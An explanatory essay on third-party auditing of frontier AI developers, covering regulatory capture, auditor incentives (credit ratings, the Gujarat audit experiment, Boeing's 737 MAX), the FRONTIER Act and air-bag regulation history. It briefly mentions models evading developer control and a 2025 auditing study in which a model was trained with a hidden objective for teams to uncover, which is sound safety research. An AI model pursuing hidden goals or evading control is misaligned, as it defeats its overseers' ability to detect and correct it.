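Exemptions also have drawbacks. Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (2009) that some companies tried to stay below the $75 million line while the exemption was still temporary. These companies invested less and paid more cash to shareholders than comparable companies. The Government Accountability Office later found that exempt companies had to correct their accounts more often than companies with the outside check. Exempt companies differ in other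 ways, so this doesn't prove that the missing check caused the errors, but the finding is still a reason not to set an exemption threshold higher than necessary.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for

Until 2026, Anthropic mainly supported laws that made developers disclose their safety practices. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, explains that the company had worried that stricter rules, written before the risks were clear, would create pointless compliance work. He thought that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, had shown that the risks were now real. He proposed a system modelled on aviation:

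- A qualified third party would have to test every model above some threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.
- The government could block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk in one of those areas, with protections against political favouritism.
- The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

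In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The draft would also override some state AI laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Safety advocates complained that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company agreed to revise it.

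Amodei's outline of 30 November goes further than the draft. It adds evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how quickly AI can improve itself, and measures to slow progress at the frontier. It would let the government block training as well as releases.

OpenAI has supported compulsory audits less consistently. Altman asked the Senate in May 2023 for a licensing agency and independent audits. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". When California passed SB 53 in 2025, Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly, and OpenAI said only afterwards that it could "live with it", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture*.

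By July 2026, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). On 15 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed the audit requirement in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment.

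OpenAI's stated reason is safety. In a memo on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. They wanted companies to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each new capability threshold.

OpenAI also has commercial reasons to support a federal law that have nothing to do with hurting startups. The law could replace several state laws with one set of rules, which OpenAI has sought before. A compulsory audit would also bind Anthropic and Google, and a firm in the Prisoner's Dilemma wants its rivals to be bound too. OpenAI would have that reason to support the law even if it had no small competitors.

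### Replies to the charge

Amodei's main reply is that Anthropic's proposals exempt small firms. In August he wrote that the company tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow frontier companies while helping smaller competitors, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or level of training spending (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Illinois's SB 315 is evidence for this, because its audit duty applies only above $500 million in revenue. The $20 million firm in the example therefore pays nothing, and a $5 million audit would cost any covered company less than 1% of its revenue. This largely answers the charge in Illinois. The threshold doesn't help a small developer in a larger group, because affiliates' revenue counts too, but such a developer can usually ask its parent company for the money.

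NetChoice and CCIA, whose members have included Google, Amazon and Meta, fought the Illinois audits. If audits protected giant companies in general, those members should have wanted them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has opposed Amodei all year on open-source AI and China, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. This is good evidence against the charge that the whole industry uses audits to keep newcomers out. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, which could gain an advantage over Google or Meta if it already had the staff, records and relationships with evaluators that an audit requires.

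Startups may well believe the charge, whatever the large companies want. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* describes San Francisco founders and venture capitalists as delighted by the White House's hands-off approach. They would welcome that approach if audits threatened startups, but founders of exempt companies might also welcome it because they expect to outgrow the exemption or dislike regulation in general.

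The most general reply is that a rule can benefit its sponsor and still be good for the public. Kahn points out that large restaurant chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than family restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and its diners are better off with the rules. The comparison favors this argument, because each restaurant competes mainly with others nearby, while an AI developer may have to compete with the largest companies in the world from its first day. The principle is still sound, so judging an audit rule means comparing the harm it prevents with its costs, including any loss of competition.

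If ten companies each paid $5 million a year for an audit, the total would be $50 million a year. To repay that amount, the audits would have to prevent one $1 billion disaster every 20 years, or one $100 billion disaster every 2,000 years. The fees are easier to justify for someone who takes the largest risks seriously. The harm from lost competition is harder to estimate. Fewer developers could mean higher prices and more concentrated power, and Sacks argues that AI is "too powerful to centralize". But Armstrong and colleagues found in their race model that adding competitors can make a disaster more likely.

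### Telling the two readings apart

A rule's details are usually more revealing than its sponsor's motives. In the late 1970s, American regulators made new coal-fired power stations install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal from the western states. In *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler traced this partly to an alliance between environmentalists and eastern producers of high-sulphur coal. A simple limit on emissions would have let power stations use low-sulphur coal instead. The scrubber rule protected the eastern producers from that competition, at considerable expense and with little benefit to the air.

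An audit law would deserve similar suspicion if it burdened small developers without making anyone much safer, for example by requiring a full new audit for every minor adaptation of a model that had already passed one.

The threshold in Anthropic's draft bill is the most suspicious detail so far. The bill would treat models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). That is a tenth of the Illinois threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts the leading models at about 10²⁷, a hundred times the draft's threshold. Sacks accepted in October that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but warned that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

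A rough calculation supports part of his warning. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million chip-hours, which cost about $14 million at $2 an hour. A $5 million audit would add more than a third to that cost, but less than half a percent to the cost of a training run with 10²⁷ operations. As chips improve, training at 10²⁵ gets cheaper, and more companies will cross that threshold unless somebody raises it.

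Anthropic may have had innocent reasons for choosing a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act uses the same figure to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk, so Anthropic may have borrowed it because it was familiar. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that users can download and strip of their safeguards. A low computing threshold also does little harm to startups if the law exempts companies with low revenue, as Illinois does. A company would have reason to resist such an exemption if it wanted to burden its rivals, but not if it wanted to control dangerous models in large companies' hands.

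How a company wants to pay for audits would also help show its motives. If the $50 billion firm and the $500 million firm in the example shared the cost of their two audits in proportion to revenue, the larger would pay about $9.9 million and the smaller about $100,000. The audits would be just as thorough but would add little to the smaller firm's costs. A large developer mainly concerned about safety should find this acceptable, since the extra $4.9 million is trivial for it.

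A leading company that accepts rules aimed at itself is harder to accuse of protecting its position. Amodei's proposed 60- to 90-day wait would restrict the leading companies first and give others time to catch up. A company that wanted only to burden small rivals would have no reason to propose it. But a company risks little by proposing a strict rule that the government is unlikely to adopt. The draft bill that Anthropic actually took to Congress set a low threshold for coverage and made it hard to block a model, so it would cover many smaller companies while leaving the leaders fairly free to release what they liked.

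Anthropic's draft is therefore better evidence for the charge than anything in SB 315, though a single draft that its sponsor has agreed to change is weak evidence. If the revised bill exempts companies with little revenue and makes it easier to stop a large company's dangerous model, the charge will be hard to sustain. Sacks will have a much better case if Anthropic strengthens neither provision.

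## When auditors depend on the companies they audit

A company that can choose its own auditor has less reason to fight an audit rule, because it may satisfy the rule by hiring a lenient auditor. The company usually also negotiates the fee, agrees the scope and decides whether to hire the same auditor again. An auditor that writes a harsh report risks losing that client and putting off others. Auditor capture can therefore happen without a bribe or a threat, and it can look like cooperation to outsiders.

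### How shopping for a rating rewards leniency

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a bond or other investment is to default, and the company selling the investment usually pays them. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) presents a mathematical model of this arrangement.

In the model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one never defaults, and a bad one defaults with probability *p*. The agency runs a test that gives the right answer with probability *e*, then shows the seller its proposed rating. The seller pays the fee *f* only if it publishes that rating. If the agency gives a good rating to an investment that later defaults, it loses reputation worth *R*.

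Suppose the test result is bad. If the agency reports this, the seller walks away and the agency earns nothing. If the agency reports a good result instead, it earns the fee. But the investment really is bad with probability *e*, and would then default with probability *p*, so the agency expects to lose *e* × *p* × *R*. Inflating the rating pays when

*f* > *e* × *p* × *R*.

In an invented example, the test is right 80% of the time, bad investments default 25% of the time and the lost reputation is worth $5 million. The expected loss is then $1 million, so a fee of $800,000 would not tempt the agency. If a boom cuts the default rate to 10%, the expected loss falls to $400,000 and the same fee would tempt it. Sellers will also pay more for a good rating when more investors take ratings at face value, as Bolton and colleagues assume they do in booms.

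Competition between agencies can make this worse. If an honest agency's test is right 80% of the time, a bad investment has a 20% chance of a good rating. If the seller approaches two such agencies whose errors are independent, the chance of at least one good rating rises to 36%. With five agencies it is 67%. If half of all investments are good, an investor who sees one good rating and doesn't know about the others will think the investment is 80% likely to be good. The true figure is 73% if the seller approached two agencies and 60% if it approached five. Bolton and colleagues found that, under a broad range of assumptions, a market with two agencies works less well than a market with one, even though two ratings could have told investors more.

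#### Mortgage ratings before 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities, and credit rating agencies rated many of them AAA, the top rating. Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006. The agencies depended on a small group of customers. In a sample of subprime mortgage deals that the Securities and Exchange Commission examined, 12 banks and other arrangers accounted for 80% of the business. In April 2007 an analyst at one agency wrote in an email that an investment "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

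Those downgrades don't prove that the agencies were dishonest. The president of Standard & Poor's said that its historical data and assumptions had significantly underestimated how bad things would get, and plenty of people without a conflict of interest made the same mistake. Bolton and colleagues cite research that is stronger evidence of bias. Griffin and Tang found that agencies often adjusted the output of their own risk models, usually in the seller's favour. He, Qian and Strahan found that large issuers received more favourable ratings than small ones, which an honest mistake about house prices wouldn't explain. Ashcraft and colleagues found that mortgage ratings were least accurate at the peak of the boom, and Becker and Milbourn found that corporate bond ratings got worse as a third agency, Fitch, gained ground.

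AI auditing has some of the same features. There are only about a dozen frontier developers, so an auditor that specialises in them can't easily do without any one of them. Concern for its reputation is also a weak deterrent to leniency when the audit concerns a rare catastrophe. If an auditor's reputation is worth $100 million and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that exposes its leniency, its expected loss from leniency is $100,000. Even the cheapest audits that Brundage and colleagues describe cost at least three times that.

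The EU's audits of online platforms are evidence that auditors can criticize the companies that pay them, since few platforms got a clean report from the auditors they had chosen and paid. But most of those auditors had thousands of other clients, and they knew the European Commission would read their work and could also investigate the platforms.

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, agreed with the three main rating agencies that sellers would pay upfront, whatever the rating. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this removes the agency's reason to inflate a rating, but the seller can still collect several ratings and publish the best. They therefore wanted to require sellers to disclose every rating they request. They also warned that an agency guaranteed its fee might do careless work, so somebody would have to check its methods.

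### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to make auditors more truthful comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the plant's air and water pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator.

The system already had rules to keep auditors honest. Audit teams needed a new certificate from the regulator every two years, an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor that filed false reports. Even so, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

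Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample was the 473 plants in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to have audits. They randomly put 233 of these plants under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

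- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks, but nobody announced the visits.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

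The researchers also arranged back-checks at some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors, to compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual emissions. For fine particles from boilers, for example, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but the back-checks found that 59% were over it. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, where they would show compliance without looking too good.

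| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants under the new one. So the improvement came from changing the auditors' incentives, not just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

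About six months after the last audit visits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. The dirtiest plants reduced their pollution the most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten.

#### What the experiment leaves open

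Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment of auditors, central payment, higher fees or back-checks. The bonus for accuracy started a year later, and they found some evidence that it helped on its own, but that evidence wasn't experimental.

They did give reasons to think each part depends on the others. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, a plant can still pay them on the side for a good report. If somebody checks their work but plants still choose them, a reputation for leniency still brings in business. And an auditor assigned at random can't do the job properly if the fee doesn't cover it. A law that adopted only one part might therefore achieve much less than the whole package did.

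The new system also did little to get audits done at plants that avoided them. In each of the two years, about 30% of the plants under it filed no report, roughly the same as under the old system, though some of these may not have been legally required to file. Better incentives for auditors improved the audits that took place, but did not remove the need to make companies accept audits.

For AI, the Gujarat package suits compliance audits much better than adequacy reviews. A back-check works well for air pollution because a second person can use the same instrument in the same place. A second AI auditor could similarly check whether a company ran a promised test before a release. But two experts can honestly disagree about whether a company's safeguards are good enough.

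### Boeing's 737 MAX

In the United States, an aircraft manufacturer can employ people who help certify its aircraft, which goes further than letting it choose an outside auditor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees approve designs and test results on the agency's behalf. Boeing pays these employees, and it also selected them when it developed the 737 MAX.

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. In September 2020 the majority staff of the House transportation committee reported that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA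 knew about this, but the staff found no evidence that anyone had told the agency.

The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey. Among respondents who did this work, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The figures come from Boeing itself, so they are hard to dismiss as a critic's exaggeration.

Delegation was only one of the causes. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2021 that Boeing had not properly told the FAA how much more powerful MCAS had become during development, and that the FAA didn't fully understand the system until after the first crash. The agency's guidance on fitting new technology to old aircraft designs was also weak. The House report describes cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers, so government employees aren't automatically more independent than private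 ones.

Congress kept the delegation system, partly because the FAA has never had enough engineers to do all the work itself. A law passed in December 2020 requires the agency to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf and forbids Boeing's managers from interfering with them. AI regulators will have the same shortage of experts, so they will probably be tempted to rely on developers' own safety teams. The 737 MAX case suggests that regulators who do this need a way to hear directly from the people doing the tests.

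### The position of AI evaluators

Even AI evaluators that take no fees from developers depend on them for access to models. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it can't study an unreleased model unless the developer agrees to show it. An evaluator that developers stopped inviting would soon have little to say about the newest models, so a non-profit evaluator still has a conflict of interest, though not a financial one.

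METR's own record is fairly reassuring. It publicly criticized an Anthropic risk report in May 2026, and the company still gave it much deeper access later that year. But this is one evaluator and one unusually willing developer. Companies that would punish a critic are also less likely to let evaluators in, so the public record will tend to overrepresent relationships that survive criticism.

Many evaluators have worked for developers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, came from OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This experience is valuable because evaluators who have trained large models know where to look for problems. Future jobs probably pose a greater risk than past ones, since an evaluator who wants to work at a developer in two years may hesitate to embarrass it now. Banning auditors from moving straight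 to a company they have audited would help, but it would also make the job less attractive in a field already short of people.

A developer's funding can create a conflict of interest even when it only pays for a test that others will use. In December 2024 it emerged that OpenAI, which had just announced a record score on a set of difficult mathematics problems called FrontierMath, had funded the test and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI, the research group that produced FrontierMath, said its contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership earlier, and admitted it should have negotiated harder to be open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. It also said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. There is no proof that OpenAI broke that promise, but readers had been judging its score without knowing that it had paid for the test.

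### Who counts as independent under the White House accord

Signatories to the White House accord promise to hire external auditors, but the accord doesn't name any (Human Resources Director, *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too*, 2026). Desai (2026) adds in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could therefore hire the firm that helped design its safety controls, ask it to examine only a few of them, and still keep its promise.

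Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells AI assessments. Another auditor makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market would protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones. Both auditors have a commercial reason to ask for strict rules about qualifications, which would bring business to established assessment firms and shut out some of their competitors. They may still be right. In Gujarat, the going rate for an audit was well below the cost of doing one properly, a sign of undercutting.

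Desai's proposals include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent reviews of audit quality. These are sensible, but they would leave the developer free to choose, pay and replace its auditor. Gujarat also required auditors to have technical qualifications, but they still falsified readings.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which grew out of the Great American AI Act, is the most detailed federal proposal so far. It would require two separate checks, depending on the developer's size over the previous three years.

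| | Compliance audit | Assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO) |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI |
| What the outsider judges | Whether the company followed its own safety framework | Whether the framework and safeguards are good enough |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
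| Who can do it | Any competent third party without a financial interest in the developer | An organisation with a licence from the Commerce Department |
| Who receives the report first | The developer | The developer and the government at the same time |

The largest developers would need both checks. A developer that broke these rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continued, far more than Illinois can impose. The bill would also replace some state rules, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. A federal audit requirement could therefore replace the one in Illinois.

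Several provisions would make an IVO harder to capture. The government would receive each report at the same time as the developer, so the developer couldn't edit the submitted version, whereas Anthropic could in METR's review. The IVO would have to disclose in the report any important limits on its access. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on whether IVOs were independent of the industry.

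But each developer would still choose its own IVO. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, sees this as a strength. He expects IVOs to compete on competence, speed and price, and thinks the threat of losing a licence will keep them rigorous. Bolton and colleagues' model suggests they may also compete on leniency. The threat of losing a licence wasn't enough in Gujarat, where the regulator could already strike off auditors but rarely had reliable evidence that their readings were false.

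The bill offers one way to get such evidence. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would issue the licences, could order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. These assessments could work like back-checks. If five developers each received two reports a year, repeating a random fifth of the reports would mean only two extra assessments. However, the bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to order any, or to use a different IVO for the repeat.

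The bill would require an IVO's licence to be revoked if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a suitable fix. That gives IVOs a strong reason to report faults that others might find. But the bill defines adequate safeguards as those that leave a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. Experts can disagree in good faith about whether a model meets that standard, so it would be difficult to prove before a disaster that an IVO had been too lenient.

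The bill also protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless the victim can show wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. Without it, few organisations would accept the work, because one mistake could bring a billion-dollar claim. But the protection removes a reason to be careful, which makes regular back-checks more important.

The bill forbids developers from making a compliance auditor's pay depend on the results, but it leaves the rules on IVOs' funding and conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary, who would have 180 days to write them. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that it still lacks truly independent verification.

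### Registries and studies

California's AB 1405, which Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors. Auditors would have had to enrol before carrying out audits required by state law, and the public could have reported misconduct through the state's website. A register makes it easier to see who is auditing whom and to exclude auditors with bad records. But listing auditors did not prevent false reports in Gujarat, where certified auditors were also on a list. A complaints channel also works poorly when only the auditor and a satisfied client see the auditor's work.

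Virginia's HB 797 requires a feasibility study that will examine the cost of overseeing verifiers. That cost is important because verifiers' work can't be rechecked without money and qualified people. The study won't change anyone's incentives by itself, but it could recommend who should choose the auditors and who should pay them. California has already created a voluntary verification system through SB 813 without first getting such recommendations.

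### Taking the choice away from the developer

Compared with the Gujarat package, most current proposals change how auditors qualify or report and leave the main incentives alone.

| System | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Back-checks | What an auditor risks by being lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | None | Its certificate, in theory |
| Gujarat, new system | Random assignment | A central pool | 20% of readings | Lower pay, and perhaps its certificate |
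| White House accord | The developer | The developer | None | Its reputation |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | The developer | The developer, whatever the result | None required | Its reputation |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The developer | Possible but optional | Its licence |
| AB 1405 | The developer | The developer | None | Public complaints |

Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, where 34 audit firms were working in the second year. With only three or four capable auditors, a developer might be assigned one without the right expertise. Changing auditors often would also expose each developer's secrets to more organisations. A regulator could reduce both problems by choosing at random from a short list of suitable auditors and fixing the appointment for, say, three years. The developer could object to a real conflict of interest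 but couldn't dismiss an auditor for an unfavourable report. Another proposal is to make insurance compulsory. Insurers would have to pay for accidents, so they would have a reason to choose strict auditors.

Pooled fees are easier to arrange. The FRONTIER Act would already charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them, and the government could collect money for audits in the same way. The amounts are small for companies of this size, though developers might object that they couldn't negotiate the price. Charging each developer in proportion to its revenue would also answer some of Sacks's complaint about fixed costs.

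#### A public overseer of auditors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit that oversees the auditors of public companies. The board decides which firms may do this work, inspects samples of their audits and can fine them. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Congress rejected a proposal to make them change auditors regularly, although three former chairs of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported it. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

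The board's inspections are a form of back-check, and accountants have tried to get round them. KPMG, one of the Big Four, hired people from the board who passed on confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. Some KPMG partners and staff used the lists to review and improve the audit files before the inspections. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The case is a good reason to keep back-checks secret and to restrict moves between an overseer and the firms it inspects. An AI overseer would hire from an even smaller group of people.

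#### Evaluators inside developers

An evaluator stationed inside a developer, as at Anthropic, can follow up on a rumour, ask an engineer why a test disappeared, and notice when official documents don't match what people do. That makes it harder for a developer to hide a problem by narrowing the scope of a yearly audit.

Working this closely also puts pressure on the evaluator. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own results are more hopeful, since the same audit firms became more truthful when their incentives changed. But Gujarat's auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, so the result may not apply to embedded evaluators, who may make friends at the company, come to share its view of which risks matter, and depend on its goodwill for access. Unlike Boeing's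 representatives, METR's staff don't depend on the developer for their salaries, which is an important protection. A law could add to it by preventing developers from sending evaluators away and by requiring evaluators to rotate between companies.

#### Testing the auditors

Regulators could also check auditors by planting a known fault and seeing whether the auditors find and report it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which a supervisor secretly changes something the auditor is supposed to measure. For AI, the regulator could ask a developer's security team to hide a flaw in a test copy of a model, or to insert a false entry in safety records. Because the regulator would know the right answer, it could score an auditor even where honest experts might disagree about a real system.

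In a similar exercise in 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. An auditor can fail a test like this through lack of skill or access as well as dishonesty, so a regulator would need to know what the auditor had been able to see before revoking its licence.

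## How earlier industries resisted safety standards, and what ended the resistance

Long before AI developers objected to audits, other industries raised most of the same objections to safety standards. In the 1970s, American carmakers argued that air bags cost too much, weren't ready and wouldn't sell, and a proposed rule took 22 years to become a permanent requirement. Requiring equipment in a car is different from checking a company, so the comparison is inexact. But the car dispute left an unusually full record, including a secret White House tape, and enough time has passed to see which objections were right.

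### Cars and air bags

Until the 1960s, most American officials blamed drivers for crashes and left car design to the manufacturers. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 gave the federal government power to set safety standards for vehicles. The first rule on protecting occupants, Standard 208, required seat belts. Few people wore them, so in 1969 the Department of Transportation proposed "passive" restraints, which work without any action by the driver or passengers. The main candidates were air bags and automatic belts.

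*Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) gives a detailed history of what followed. Albaum was an officer of an insurance company that campaigned for air bags and says he isn't neutral, but he relies heavily on government files and interviews with both sides.

The carmakers disagreed about air bags at first. General Motors' president, Edward Cole, disliked seat belts, and in 1970 his company offered to make air bags standard by the 1975 model year. Ford thought the technology was "still in its infancy" and wanted much more testing. It preferred an ignition interlock, which stops a car from starting until the people in the front seats fasten their belts.

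In April 1971, Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca of Ford complained to President Nixon about the cost of safety rules. Nixon's adviser John Ehrlichman later testified that Nixon had told him to have the regulations stopped. That October, the Department of Transportation postponed its requirement for passive restraints, such as airbags, from 1973 to 1975. In the meantime, it let manufacturers use interlocks, which kept a car from starting until the front seat belts were fastened. The department cited no research on whether interlocks worked, because there was none. A White House memo to Nixon reported that the manufacturers found the new date entirely acceptable but would say publicly that they wanted a later one.

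These records are much stronger evidence of regulatory capture than anyone has produced for the deleted AI audit clauses, because they show what the company asked for, whom it asked and what the president then ordered. But the original deadline was a real problem for the manufacturers, and the regulator acknowledged that meeting it would cause them severe financial hardship.

Drivers hated the interlock, and in 1974 Congress banned any rule requiring it. Two years later, Transportation Secretary William Coleman found passive restraints feasible and affordable but suspended the requirement because he expected the public to resist them. He proposed a trial of up to 500,000 cars. His successor, Brock Adams, thought the trial unnecessary and ordered passive restraints in all new cars by the 1984 model year.

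#### The 1981 withdrawal and the Supreme Court

Car sales then collapsed, and the Reagan administration promised the industry relief from regulation. In April 1981 the administration postponed the first deadline by a year, even though it estimated that the delay would cause 75 to 490 additional deaths. In October it withdrew the requirement.

The regulator gave the manufacturers' weak plans for compliance as its reason for dropping the rule. It had once expected air bags in 60% of new cars, but the companies now planned to put automatic belts in about 99%. Most of these belts would be easy to detach permanently, so the regulator doubted that they would save many lives and thought the rule no longer justified its cost of about $1 billion.

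Insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the government. Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, wrote that if detachable belts didn't work, the logical response was to require air bags, which the regulator had never considered: "Not one sentence of its rulemaking statement discusses the airbags-only option." All nine justices agreed on that point, though four thought the regulator had adequately explained its doubts about detachable belts. The court told the regulator to reconsider and give proper reasons, but it didn't order anyone to install air bags.

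The same reasoning applies to the complaint that AI audits would be just for show, which is as much an argument for stricter audits as for none. But courts can demand an explanation only from a government agency, so a legislature can delete an audit clause without giving one.

#### From mandate to selling point

In 1984 the department issued a new rule that phased in air bags or automatic belts and covered all cars after 1989. According to an LSU Law outline of the dispute, the requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate seat belt laws. Carmakers lobbied for such laws, while supporters of air bags lobbied for versions that fell short of the federal conditions. California's law would have become void if the department had counted it toward the two-thirds. The exception never took effect.

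Phasing in the passive-restraint standard also protected manufacturers in court. Alexis Geier sued Honda after she was injured in a 1987 car without an air bag. The federal standard required passive restraints in only some of that year's cars, according to FindLaw's case summary. In 2000 the Supreme Court blocked her claim because it conflicted with the standard. A federal AI law that phased in audits could block similar lawsuits against developers unless Congress said otherwise.

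Ford began offering the public a driver's air bag on two 1986 models for about $815. By February 1987 it had sold 749 cars with the air bag. Demand grew after newspapers and television began reporting on drivers who had walked away from severe crashes, and within a few years manufacturers were using air bags to compete. When Congress made them compulsory in 1991, the industry's trade association accepted the aim and objected mainly to the timetable and to a law that named one technology.

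Albaum concludes that regulation and the market worked together. The rule made companies offer some form of automatic protection, and customers then chose air bags over automatic belts. Side air bags later spread without a mandate, and by the end of 2002 about a third of new vehicles had them.

### Which of the carmakers' objections were right

Early demand for air bags was a poor guide to what people would want once they had seen them work. The carmakers were right that few buyers wanted them in the 1970s. General Motors sold only about 10,000 cars with air bags before it stopped offering them in 1976, and a government survey ten years later found that only a third of people would pay roughly what an air bag cost.

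Automakers' fear of lawsuits over air bags proved exaggerated. By August 1996, Chrysler had faced 200 cases alleging faulty air bags, and no jury had awarded damages against it. General Motors had won 11 of its 12 jury verdicts.

Supporters exaggerated too. In 1977 the regulator estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. By October 2003 it estimated that air bags had saved roughly 13,400 lives in total. The gap arose partly because many older cars still had no air bags and far more people were wearing seat belts.

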